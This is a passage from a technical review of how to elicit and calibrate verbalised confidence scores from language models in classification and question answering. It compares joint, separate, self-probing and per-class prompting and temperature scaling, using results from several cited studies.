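Two of the rival methods use the share of correct answers as the target, so they differ mainly in when the model states its confidence. When the confidence came before the reasoning, AUROC on mathematics was 0.681 for the smaller model and 0.508 for the larger. When it came after the answer, AUROC was 0.793 and 0.787. Some of this difference may come from training, since the method that put confidence before reasoning had no separate first stage to prevent a collapse.

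The researchers also swapped the two targets, which raised ECE at both model sizes on the three test sets outside mathematics. For the larger model on GPQA, for example, ECE was 0.143 with the targets swapped and 0.025 without. On mathematics, the smaller model's ECE was slightly lower with the targets swapped, at 0.024 against 0.028. The evidence for matching each number to its own target is fairly good on unfamiliar questions and mixed on familiar ones.

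None of this evidence comes from classification with a fixed set of labels. Giving the confidence later probably helps mostly because of the reasoning, and a reply with only a label and a number contains no reasoning.

### When the model computes its confidence

A model may work out its confidence only when it reaches the confidence field, or it may assess each answer automatically as it writes it and retrieve the stored result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers.

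Their prompt shows a question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, then asks for a rating in one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:" for the model to complete. The activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the network has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. Any confidence signal there must have arisen without the request.

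The researchers changed the activations at chosen tokens and watched what happened to the rating:

- **Steering.** They took the average activations for 25 high-confidence answers, subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, and added the difference at one token. At the line break this raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
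- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which drove the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token brought back none.
- **Swapping.** They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell by more than it did when both questions had high confidence. The reverse swap raised it.
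- **Blocking.** With a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the question and answer. About 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. Cutting the colon off from the line break changed about 21%.

Together these results favour storage, in which the model gathers the information at the line break and retrieves it at the final colon. But the effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues regard storage as the main route but not the only one. Cutting the direct link from the colon to the line break had no effect with the long ten-class prompt, probably because the information also travels through the many tokens in between. The main pattern recurred in Qwen 2.5 7B and, less completely, in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. It also appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, although swapping had a clear effect in only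 one direction there.

They also tested the last token before the answer, from which the model predicts the answer's first token. Steering, patching and averaging out the activations at that token all left the rating unchanged. This bears on the objection about early choices, because the rating doesn't appear to draw on any leaning the model has towards an answer at that point. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the line-break activations explained a further 38%, so the rating wasn't just a readout of token probabilities.

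This suggests that a joint prompt should ask for the label before the confidence. The model can then form its assessment just after the label and use it a few tokens later, without a second call. If the confidence comes first, the model gives the number before it forms this assessment.

This inference has a gap because the main experiments supplied the answer and then asked for the rating, whereas a joint prompt includes the rating request before the model answers. The researchers originally collected the answers with a joint prompt, which had the rating instructions at the start, but they did not intervene on that prompt. Its ratings correlated at 0.63 with the later ones for the same questions and answers, so the two procedures give related but far from identical numbers.

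A model's stored assessment of its answer may be inaccurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. The models later decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Verbal ratings predicted that decision better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, with a median AUROC difference of 0.13. The difference was only 0.018 for token probabilities. Verbalised confidence may thus measure how likely the model is to commit to its label, which is related to the label's correctness but distinct from it.

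### Top-k prompts and full distributions

With a plain joint prompt, the model returns one label and one number. Top-k prompting asks for the k most likely labels with a probability for each. If the film reviews had five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", a prompt with k = 2 might produce "neutral" at 55 and "negative" at 30, leaving 15 for the other three. The aim is to make the model consider an alternative label before it states a high number.

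Field order matters here as well. If the reply gives each label followed by its probability, the model writes 55 before it has named the rival. Listing both labels before either number lets the model take the rival into account when it writes the first number.

When k equals the number of labels, the model replies with a full probability distribution over the classes, such as `{"positive": 0.05, "negative": 0.95}`. Each number belongs to a named class, so its meaning is clear even though the model has not yet written a label. The program takes the class with the largest probability as the label.

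Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, tested such prompts on three classification tasks with fixed labels: IMDB film reviews (2 labels), short messages (6 emotions) and spoken-style requests (60 intents). The prompt tells the model to choose a label, assign it a confidence, and then output only the distribution over the labels. For the review "Everyone should take a look at this movie", one reply gave 0.99 to "positive" and 0.01 to "negative".

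The stated probabilities don't always sum to 1. They summed to 1 in over 95% of replies from Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet on the film reviews and emotions, but in only 75%, 74% and 58% of replies from Mixtral 8×7B on the three tasks. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses multiple-choice questions about images, leaves the sums uncorrected so that a model can rate several options as plausible or all of them as unlikely. A user who needs class probabilities has to divide each number by the total.

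#### Why temperature scaling needs logarithms

Stated distributions can be overconfident, and temperature scaling looks like an obvious remedy. But its formula expects logits, which can take any value, whereas stated probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Putting probabilities into the formula in place of logits squeezes them together. With K classes and T = 1, no class can come out above

e ÷ (K − 1 + e), where e ≈ 2.718

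A model that is completely certain of one label out of two ends up at 0.73. With 60 labels, complete certainty becomes 0.04.

A smaller T sharpens the distribution again, and fitting T to labelled data will push it that way. On the film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which normally calls for a T above 1. The value that Wang and colleagues obtained by using them directly was 0.31, because most of the adjustment went into undoing the squeeze. It can't undo it fully, as a calculation for two labels shows:

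| Stated probability | Used directly, T = 1 | Used directly, T = 0.31 | Logarithm first, T = 1 | Logarithm first, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

At T = 0.31, the value 0.95 is almost unchanged, but 0.60 becomes too high and 0.99 too low. No choice of T leaves all three unchanged.

The remedy is to turn the probabilities back into something like logits before scaling them. The formula that produces probabilities from logits uses exponentials, so its inverse uses logarithms:

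z_k = ln(p_k) + constant

The constant is the same for every class and cancels out, so any value will do. The original logits remain unknown, but these substitutes reproduce the stated distribution exactly at T = 1, provided it sums to 1. If it doesn't, the formula rescales it so that it does. Combining the two steps gives

corrected p_k = p_k^(1/T) ÷ [sum over all classes j of p_j^(1/T)]

T now has its usual effect. A stated probability of 0 has no logarithm, so the user must first replace it with a small positive number. Dang and colleagues similarly keep every value slightly away from 0 and 1 when they convert confidences to log-odds.

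With T fitted on about 2,000 to 5,000 labelled examples per task and the models generating without randomness, the correction lowered the ECE in all nine combinations of model and task:

| Model | Film reviews | Emotions | 60 intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.037 → 0.031 | 0.071 → 0.033 | 0.145 → 0.072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.052 → 0.010 | 0.078 → 0.039 | 0.111 → 0.078 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.034 → 0.018 | 0.169 → 0.049 | 0.153 → 0.100 |

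The fitted T was above 1 in seven of the nine cases. The exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews (0.64) and on emotions (0.83). In both, the correction made the model more confident. A user who assumed that every model is overconfident, and flattened the probabilities without checking labelled examples, would have made calibration worse in those two cases.

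## Separate prompting: the confidence in a call of its own

A user can also collect the label with an ordinary classification prompt and ask for the confidence in a separate call, so the request for a number can't influence the label. The user can also ask for confidence in existing labels, such as those from people or an older classifier.

At least four designs are called separate or two-stage prompting. Their prompts contain different text, so their confidence scores mean different things. The templates below use the review "too much of the humor falls flat", which the model has labelled "negative".

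### A second turn in the same conversation

After the model has replied with its label, the user sends another message:

```
How likely is it that the label you just gave is correct?
Reply with one whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to
100 (certainly right) and nothing else.
```

The model's input for this call is the whole conversation: the instruction, the review and its own reply. The number it gives is its estimate of how likely "negative" is to be right for this review. A joint prompt with the label first elicits the same quantity, P(c | x, y), so the two designs are similar. The main difference is that with separate prompting, the model receives the confidence question only after it has written the label.

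Tian and colleagues used this design for question answering in *Just Ask for Calibration*. In one version, the model reasoned before it answered, and the reasoning stayed in the conversation when the model rated its answer. In another, the model listed several guesses in the first turn and gave each a probability in the second.

This design can bias the model towards its own answer. The conversation shows "negative" as the model's reply, and any reasoning left in it probably supports that label. The bias may be modest, since the models Kim and Kang tested favoured their own wrong answers only slightly, but that test didn't use a second turn. Asking about an answer can also suggest to the model that it was wrong.

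### A fresh session with a proposed label

Self-probing starts a new session and supplies the label as a proposal:

```
Film review: too much of the humor falls flat
Possible labels: "positive", "negative"
Proposed label: "negative"
How likely is it that the proposed label is correct?
Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.
```

The model again estimates how likely "negative" is to be right, but it no longer has the earlier conversation or any sign of who proposed the label. Xiong and colleagues based the design on the observation that people often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The prompt resembles the one for Kadavath and colleagues' P(True).

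In the self-probing template from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, the model must also analyse the proposed answer and give brief reasoning before its confidence. A comparison between that template and a plain joint prompt therefore varies both the session and the reasoning. The template above leaves out the reasoning.

In a fresh session, the model has no earlier answer to defend, but it can be too ready to accept any plausible label, as Kim and Kang's models were. The prompt suggests "negative" and gives no argument against it. Listing the other labels, as the template does, at least shows the model the alternatives.

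The second call can also disagree with the first. If the first call labels a text "negative" and the second gives that label a confidence of 20%, the second call favours "positive". In a joint reply, "negative, 20%" would be a contradiction, but separate calls can reach different judgements. It is safer to keep the label and treat it as doubtful. Switching to "positive" would make the second call the classifier, so a user should first check on labelled examples that it classifies better than the first.

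*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a similar prompt with multiple-choice questions. After each of four models answered, a separate call gave it the question, the four options and its own answer, and asked it for one of ten confidence levels. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. But in all four models, the ratings helped predict whether the model would decline to answer when it later had that option, even after controlling for token probabilities.

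### Confidence without a label

The call can also leave the label out:

```
Film review: too much of the humor falls flat
If you had to label this review "positive" or "negative",
how likely is it that you would choose the correct label?
Do not state the label. Reply with one whole number from
0 to 100 and nothing else.
```

The number now estimates the model's chance of labelling this review correctly, like Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). A random guess between two labels is right half the time, so values far below 50 make little sense, whereas confidence in a particular label can sensibly fall to 0.

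Kumaran and colleagues show how this quantity differs from confidence in a chosen answer. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each question with the options in different orders, and used the share of right answers as a difficulty score. If 14 of the 20 runs are right, the score is 0.70 for the question as a whole. The model's confidence in each run depends on the option it chose. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, its confidence would match the score only on average over the runs.

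Leaving the label out of the confidence prompt keeps the model from defending or simply accepting it, but the model then rates only the text's difficulty. If it misreads a sarcastic review that looks easy, its confidence stays high because the prompt doesn't show that it chose "positive". The design therefore suits decisions made before classification, such as whether to send a text to a stronger model or straight to a person, but it is a poor way to decide which labels to trust afterwards.

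### One call per candidate class

The last design asks about every label in turn. Suppose the label list also includes "neutral":

```
Film review: too much of the humor falls flat
Possible label: "neutral"
How likely is it that this label is correct?
Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100 and nothing else.
```

The program repeats the call with "positive" and "negative" and takes the label with the highest score, so it needs no earlier classification call. Each score estimates the probability of a named class. Because the model has given no earlier answer, its scores can't be biased towards one. It may still overestimate the probability of plausible labels, but every label is now equally exposed to that bias.

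Nothing makes the scores from separate calls sum to 1. Suppose they are 0.8 for "negative", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.1 for "positive", a total of 1.4. The usual remedy is to divide each score by the total:

0.8 ÷ 1.4 = 0.57, 0.5 ÷ 1.4 = 0.36, 0.1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.07

Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, give this formula for the token probability of "True" in a true/false question about each class. The same arithmetic applies to written scores, with the same two assumptions. The first is that exactly one label on the list is right. If a text can have several labels, the scores may reasonably sum to 1.4, and dividing by that sum would distort them. The second is that every score is too high by the same factor, here 1.4, so that the ratios between scores can be trusted.

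The answer changes if we assume the three calls are independent yes/no judgements and calculate how likely each label is, given that exactly one "yes" is right. "Negative" then gets a weight of 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36, "neutral" gets 0.09 and "positive" gets 0.01. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.46, gives the last column.

| Label | Score from its own call | Divided by the sum | Treated as independent judgements |
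|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| neutral | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| positive | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Both methods choose "negative", but a threshold of 0.7 accepts that label under one and refers it to a person under the other. The calls are also unlikely to be independent, since they all go to the same model about the same text. Only labelled examples can show which method is closer to the truth.

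Dividing by the sum also discards information. Scores of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.05 suggest that none of the labels fits, but they too become 0.57, 0.36 and 0.07. A user should therefore record the original total and check texts where it is unusually low.

Pauk and Pacheco tried verbalised scores for each class on tweets by members of the US Congress, which they classified by five moral foundations, such as care and harm. They ran each prompt several times and averaged the scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, choosing labels by these scores gave an F1 (a measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is best) of 0.416, against 0.498 for the true/false token probabilities. The true/false method had an advantage, because its prompt included five worked examples and the verbalised prompt had none. The verbalised scores also leaned towards one class, "authority/subversion". Dividing each score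 by the sum of the scores for that text can't correct this bias, because it scales them all equally.

### Separate scores in text annotation

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, used confidence scores from a separate call to decide which texts people should label. They had GPT-4o classify online requests as polite or impolite, headlines by their stance on global warming, and news articles by political leaning, with three possible labels for the headlines and three for the articles.

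Gligorić and colleagues first asked the model for a label. If it replied "polite", they used a second prompt to ask how likely it was that the text was polite, repeating the text and requesting a number between 0 and 1. They took the two-stage idea from Tian and colleagues, but their second prompt doesn't mention that the model had chosen the label, so as written it is a self-probing prompt.

In all three collections, accuracy was higher among texts with higher scores. The paper calls this calibration, but it is closer to discrimination.

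The aim was to estimate a fact about the whole collection, such as the share of articles that lean left, with few human labels. With 1 for a left-leaning article and 0 for any other, the estimate of the share is the average over all articles of

λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) × r ÷ π

Here π is the probability of choosing the article for human labelling, r is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 if not, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the model's labels.

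An article that the model wrongly labels left-leaning, with λ = 1 and π = 0.1, contributes 1 if nobody checks it and 1 − 1 ÷ 0.1 = −9 if somebody does. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, which is the human label. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the model's labels are. With π = 0.5, the two possible contributions are 1 and −1, which still average 0 but vary far less. People should therefore check likely errors more often. To find them, a small prediction program estimates from the human labels so far how much error to expect at each confidence score, and texts with more expected error get a larger π.

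The table shows the results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means the estimate is as precise as one from 650 human labels alone. The comparison method picks texts for human labelling at random and gives the model's labels full weight.

| Quantity estimated | Gain with confidence scores | Gain with the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging words on politeness | 30% | −17% |
| Effect of words such as "we" on politeness | 319% | −8% |
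| Link between words such as "proven" and stance | 103% | 14% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% |

Confidence scores don't account for all of the gain, because the full method also tunes λ. In a further test on the headlines, Gligorić and colleagues added random noise to the scores. The gain was 43.5% without noise and between 39.6% and 42.8% with it, even when the scores no longer differed significantly between right and wrong labels. The comparison method had a loss of 3.5%. The researchers present these results as evidence that the method tolerates poor scores. The results also imply that the scores contributed only a few percentage points of the gain on this task.

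Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, adapted these prompts to 37 annotation tasks with fixed labels and ran them on 18 models. They wanted to know how often replacing human labels with model labels changes a statistical conclusion, such as that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

They found the confidence scores "not very well calibrated", though GPT-4o did better than the 18-model average on most tasks. They also compared three ways of choosing texts for human labelling: at random, by lowest confidence, and with the prediction program from Gligorić and colleagues. For a given number of human labels, the method made very little difference to the risk of a wrong conclusion.

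The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since the noise test also found little benefit from the scores. The averages in Baumann and colleagues include models with only 1 to 4 billion parameters, whose confidence is probably less informative. Sampling only low-confidence texts also makes the sample unrepresentative, which could cancel the advantage of catching more errors. Together the studies suggest that separate scores from GPT-4o contain information about correctness, but that using them to choose which texts humans label is often barely better than choosing at random. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may give better scores.

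### What the extra calls cost

Every separate design sends the text to a model at least twice. Suppose the classification instruction takes 60 tokens, a review 300 and the confidence question 30, while a label or a number takes 3. The totals for one review with three possible labels are then:

| Design | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint prompt | 1 | 390 | 6 |
| Second turn | 2 | 753 | 6 |
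| Self-probing | 2 | 693 | 6 |
| Confidence without a label | 2 | 750 | 6 |
| One call per class | 3 | 999 | 9 |

Designs with two calls need nearly twice as many input tokens as a joint prompt, and the ratio approaches two as texts get longer. The per-class design needs more input as the number of labels grows. With 60 labels, it would need 19,980 input tokens, 51 times as many as the joint prompt.

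Self-probing is slightly cheaper than a second turn here because its second prompt leaves out the classification instruction. Leaving it out is risky if the instruction defines the labels, because the model would then judge whether "negative" is correct without the user's definition. A second turn always includes the definitions. It also begins with exactly the same text as the first call, and some providers charge less for a repeated opening if it is long enough.

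Separate prompting can be inexpensive for short texts. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all their calls to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which covered 145,277 texts with at least five versions of the classification prompt for each. That is roughly 0.04 cents per label, including the confidence calls.

The output of a separate call can add more to its cost than the repeated text, since output tokens usually have a higher price than input tokens. Gligorić and colleagues limited replies to 5 tokens, but a self-probing prompt that asks for reasoning can produce hundreds. A model that reasons by default may do so in both calls. Some models also write at length when told not to. Kumaran and colleagues allowed most of their models 3 output tokens but had to allow DeepSeek 5,000.

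Separate calls also take time. In a second turn or self-probing, the confidence call must wait for the label. The other two designs can run all their calls at once, but may still need too many. Pauk and Pacheco timed predicting a tweet's moral foundation together with the roles of three people or things mentioned in it. Each role had 16 possible labels, so one pass over every candidate took 5 + 3 × 16 = 53 calls. With several runs of each, verbalised scores took 179 seconds. True/false token probabilities, which also need a call per candidate, took 12 seconds, and multiple-choice prompts took 1.7 seconds.

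### Sending the second call to another model

Self-probing and per-class prompts contain everything needed to judge a label, so any model can answer them. If a different model does, the number is that model's confidence in the label, not the classifier's. This is useful if the two models make different mistakes, because a model that misread a review once may misread it again when it checks the label. A cheaper second model also makes the extra call cheaper, though it may be worse at spotting errors. If the second model is stronger, it is worth checking whether using it as the classifier would work better.

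The other two designs work less well with a different model. A program can pass the conversation to another model for a second turn, but the phrase "the label you just gave" would then be false, and the new model might defend an answer it never gave. When the call contains no label, the question is about the model's own chance of success, so another model's reply would describe how hard the review is for that model, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is for the classifier.

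## What happens when joint and separate prompting are compared

Joint and separate prompting can produce different labels as well as different confidence scores, and calibration depends on both. Suppose a model classifies 100 film reviews with each method, and its confidence scores average 90% both times. If 85% of its labels are right with the joint prompt and 80% with the separate prompt, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 5 percentage points with the joint prompt and 10 with the separate one.

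### Why the labels must be the same

When joint and separate prompts produce different labels, the worse classifier can look better. Suppose both prompts give 80 of 100 reviews a confidence of 0.95 and the other 20 a confidence of 0.60. Their labels differ on only five reviews, all with a confidence of 0.60, and only the joint prompt labels those five correctly.

| | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
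| Right labels at 0.95 | 70 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Right labels at 0.60 | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| AUROC | 0.578 | 0.688 |

The separate prompt makes five more mistakes than the joint prompt but has a lower ECE and a higher AUROC. The extra mistakes are all among the low-confidence answers. They lower ECE by bringing accuracy there closer to the stated confidence of 0.60, and they raise AUROC by putting more of the mistakes at the bottom of the confidence ranking.

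A fair comparison uses the same labels for both methods and collects a confidence score from each. The simplest way is to run the joint prompt and put each label it produces into the separate prompt. For self-probing, the program inserts the label as the proposed answer. For a second turn, it writes the label into the conversation as the model's reply and leaves out the joint confidence, which the model might otherwise repeat.

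One could instead run the two designs independently and compare only the reviews that got the same label from both, but those are probably the easier reviews. The prompts should also match in scale, wording and amount of reasoning. None of the published comparisons below clearly meets all these conditions.

### Two stages on GPT-3.5

Tian and colleagues made an early comparison of joint and separate prompting in 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. The model answered in free text, and a language model judged whether each answer matched the reference answer.

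The researchers used a joint prompt to ask for the best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct, and a two-stage prompt to ask for them in separate turns. Both designs also had versions with two or four guesses, where the researchers took the guess with the highest probability as the answer.

The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling. The researchers fitted the temperature on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this for each fifth.

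| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guess, joint | 0.068 → 0.076 | 0.234 → 0.084 | 0.389 → 0.256 |
| One guess, two-stage | 0.131 → 0.099 | 0.340 → 0.203 | 0.431 → 0.245 |
| Two guesses, joint | 0.050 → 0.053 | 0.132 → 0.050 | 0.361 → 0.115 |
| Two guesses, two-stage | 0.047 → 0.045 | 0.169 → 0.040 | 0.395 → 0.101 |
| Four guesses, joint | 0.054 → 0.057 | 0.065 → 0.051 | 0.203 → 0.189 |
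| Four guesses, two-stage | 0.050 → 0.051 | 0.130 → 0.046 | 0.270 → 0.156 |

With one guess, the joint prompt had the lower ECE on all three sets, by 0.042 to 0.106. With two guesses, the largest gap was 0.037. Across all nine comparisons, the joint prompt had the lower ECE in seven before temperature scaling, but the two-stage prompt did in seven afterwards. So when the model gave several guesses, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, could remove most of the two-stage prompt's disadvantage. With one guess, a large gap remained on SciQ even after scaling.

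A user with some labelled examples would therefore reach a different conclusion from a user with none. But most of the differences after scaling are small, and only the one-guess gap on SciQ is above 0.04.

Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage. With one guess, the joint prompt scored higher than the separate prompt on all three datasets: 0.879 against 0.855, 0.744 against 0.677, and 0.545 against 0.483. This area rises when answers are more accurate as well as when confidence ranks them better. They don't report accuracy for each prompt, so the joint prompt may have scored higher only because its answers were more accurate.

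As printed, the first turn of the two-stage prompt for several guesses asks only for guesses, but its example format includes a slot for the probability of the first guess. If the researchers used the prompt in that form, the rows for that prompt don't fully separate the answer from the confidence, which might help explain why the gap shrank.

P(True), estimated from repeated samples, had an ECE of 0.164, 0.312 and 0.470 on the three sets, worse than the one-guess joint prompt on each.

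The main tables include two-stage results only for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Llama 2, they include only joint prompts. The researchers noted that the two designs sometimes differed drastically in calibration, and left the reason as an open question. The experiments all used open question answering and models that are now very old, so they don't show which design a user should choose for classification today.

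### Self-probing and top-k prompts

Xiong and colleagues compared five prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- a plain joint prompt
- a joint prompt with reasoning before the answer
- a multi-step prompt, in which the model rates each step of its reasoning and a program multiplies the ratings, so that three steps at 0.9 give 0.73
- a top-k prompt
- self-probing

Only self-probing asks for confidence in a separate prompt. That prompt also included an instruction to rate the proposed answer, "not the one you think correct", presumably to keep the model from rating its own answer when the two differ.

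The plain joint prompt left much room for improvement. Over eight test sets, GPT-3.5 averaged an ECE of 0.377 and an AUROC of 0.551, and GPT-4 averaged 0.180 and 0.627. The researchers compared all five prompts on five of these sets. Self-probing beat the plain prompt most consistently on GPT-4, and top-k did best on GPT-3.5, but no prompt was best on every set.

Xiong and colleagues showed the self-probing results only in a bar chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Some of it may come from the reasoning in the self-probing prompt. They recommended combining top-k prompts with repeated sampling, because top-k was about as good as self-probing on GPT-4 and needed no second call.

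Three of the five sets have fixed options, which makes them closer to classification: yes/no questions that need everyday knowledge, and multiple-choice questions on law and on business ethics. This is how GPT-3.5 did on them when the researchers replaced the plain joint prompt with top-k:

| Test set | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 0.658 → 0.613 | 0.260 → 0.140 | 0.528 → 0.613 |
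| Law | 0.455 → 0.422 | 0.443 → 0.167 | 0.505 → 0.589 |
| Business ethics | 0.670 → 0.670 | 0.234 → 0.124 | 0.552 → 0.733 |

Top-k lowered the ECE without raising accuracy on any of the three sets, so the confidence itself must have improved. The researchers argued that their prompts lowered the ECE largely by making answers more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but that can't explain this result. A plain joint prompt may be too weak a baseline for separate prompting, since a better joint prompt can achieve large gains in a single call.

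### Disaster tweets with five labels

The closest test on classification is in *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025). It used 3,000 English tweets, 300 from each of ten disasters between 2016 and 2019. Each tweet had one of five labels: caution and advice, damage to infrastructure, injured or dead people, rescue or donation effort, and sympathy and support.

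They mainly wanted to know whether a model states better confidence if it also quotes the words in the tweet that support its label. They tested three versions of the task: the label alone, a quotation followed by the label, and the label followed by a quotation. For each version, they asked for the confidence either in the same reply or in a separate prompt, with wording based on the one-guess prompts from Tian and colleagues. The separate prompt included the quotation if there was one.

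They tested four models but published two-stage errors for only two of them.

| Model | What the model writes | Accuracy | Joint ECE | Two-stage ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Label only | 0.884 | 0.063 | 0.069 |
| | Quotation, label | 0.888 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| | Label, quotation | 0.896 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o | Label only | 0.911 | 0.081 | not given |
| | Quotation, label | 0.916 | 0.048 | not given |
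| | Label, quotation | 0.922 | 0.063 | not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Label only | 0.810 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| | Quotation, label | 0.821 | 0.065 | 0.041 |
| | Label, quotation | 0.845 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Mistral 7B | Label only | 0.733 | 0.223 | not given |
| | Quotation, label | 0.801 | 0.171 | not given |
| | Label, quotation | 0.801 | 0.171 | not given |

Two-stage confidence had the lower ECE in five of the six comparisons, the opposite of the one-guess result on GPT-3.5. The differences for GPT-4o mini are small. With 3,000 tweets, its accuracy alone has a standard error of about 0.006, as large as the difference in the first row. Llama's improvement of about 0.025 in two versions is more convincing.

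The result also depends on the measure. dela Cruz and colleagues computed a version of ECE that uses bins of equal size, and two-stage confidence again did better in five of the six cases. They also computed the static calibration error, which averages the errors calculated separately for each of the five labels. On that measure, two-stage confidence was worse in four cases and tied in two. For Llama with the label only, two-stage prompting raised the static calibration error from 0.046 to 0.059 but lowered the ECE from 0.075 to 0.050. Two-stage confidence may have matched accuracy better over all tweets but less well within individual labels.

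The paper breaks down GPT-4o mini's accuracy by disaster for the joint prompts but gives no separate accuracy for the two-stage runs. If the two designs produced different labels, part of the difference in ECE could come from accuracy. The results for prompts that ask for a quotation have a similar problem. Mistral's accuracy rose by 0.068 when it quoted the tweet, and its ECE fell by 0.052. For a model that is overconfident throughout, the gain in accuracy alone could explain the fall in ECE. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 0.005 when the quotation came first, but its ECE fell by 0.033, so its confidence must have changed.

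The researchers also replaced the quotations in GPT-4o mini's two-stage prompt with random phrases from elsewhere in the tweet. When the quotation had come before the label, this raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.074, about the same as with no quotation (0.069). Quotations chosen for a different task, finding tweets that ask for help, gave an ECE of 0.048. The model's confidence was thus better calibrated when the second call included relevant evidence than when it included random phrases or no quotation.

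Calibration error varied more between disasters than between prompt designs. With the joint label-only prompt, GPT-4o mini's ECE ranged from 0.032 on an earthquake in Italy to 0.105 on wildfires in Canada, though samples of 300 tweets make these values noisy. The study reports no AUROC, so it can't show which design is more useful for finding mistakes for people to check.

### A larger gap on factual questions

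In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. For example, "Name one person who received this award" has one right answer if the question covers a single year and several if it covers a decade. Two of the methods correspond to joint and separate prompting, and neither asks for reasoning. In the joint prompt, the model gives an answer and its confidence, while in the separate prompt it is shown the question and answer and gives only a confidence number.

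On questions with one right answer, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48% of the time. Its average confidence was 95% with the joint prompt and 64% with the separate one. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it was at least 0.47 with the joint prompt and at least 0.16 with the separate one.

The next table shows AUROC. In each cell, the first value is for questions with one right answer and the second is for an equal mix of all four kinds of question. In the last column, the separate prompt also lists several candidate answers.

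| Model | Joint | Separate | Separate, with candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.583 → 0.552 | 0.692 → 0.628 | 0.765 → 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.691 → 0.601 | 0.670 → 0.648 | 0.749 → 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.584 → 0.558 | 0.665 → 0.639 | 0.665 → 0.661 |

The first value in each cell matters most for a classifier with one right label per text. Asking for confidence separately worked clearly better for two of these models and slightly worse for Qwen 2.5 14B. Listing candidates helped both Qwen models by more than 0.07. Question answering requires generating the candidates first, but a classification prompt can list the labels. Listing them in a separate call seems worthwhile.

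A joint prompt can list alternatives too, and this can raise its AUROC above that of a separate prompt. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, Llama 3.1 70B had an AUROC of 0.640 with the plain joint prompt, 0.674 with the separate prompt and 0.695 with a joint top-k prompt. On the researchers' own questions with one right answer, however, the top-k prompt reached only 0.607, below the separate prompt's 0.665.

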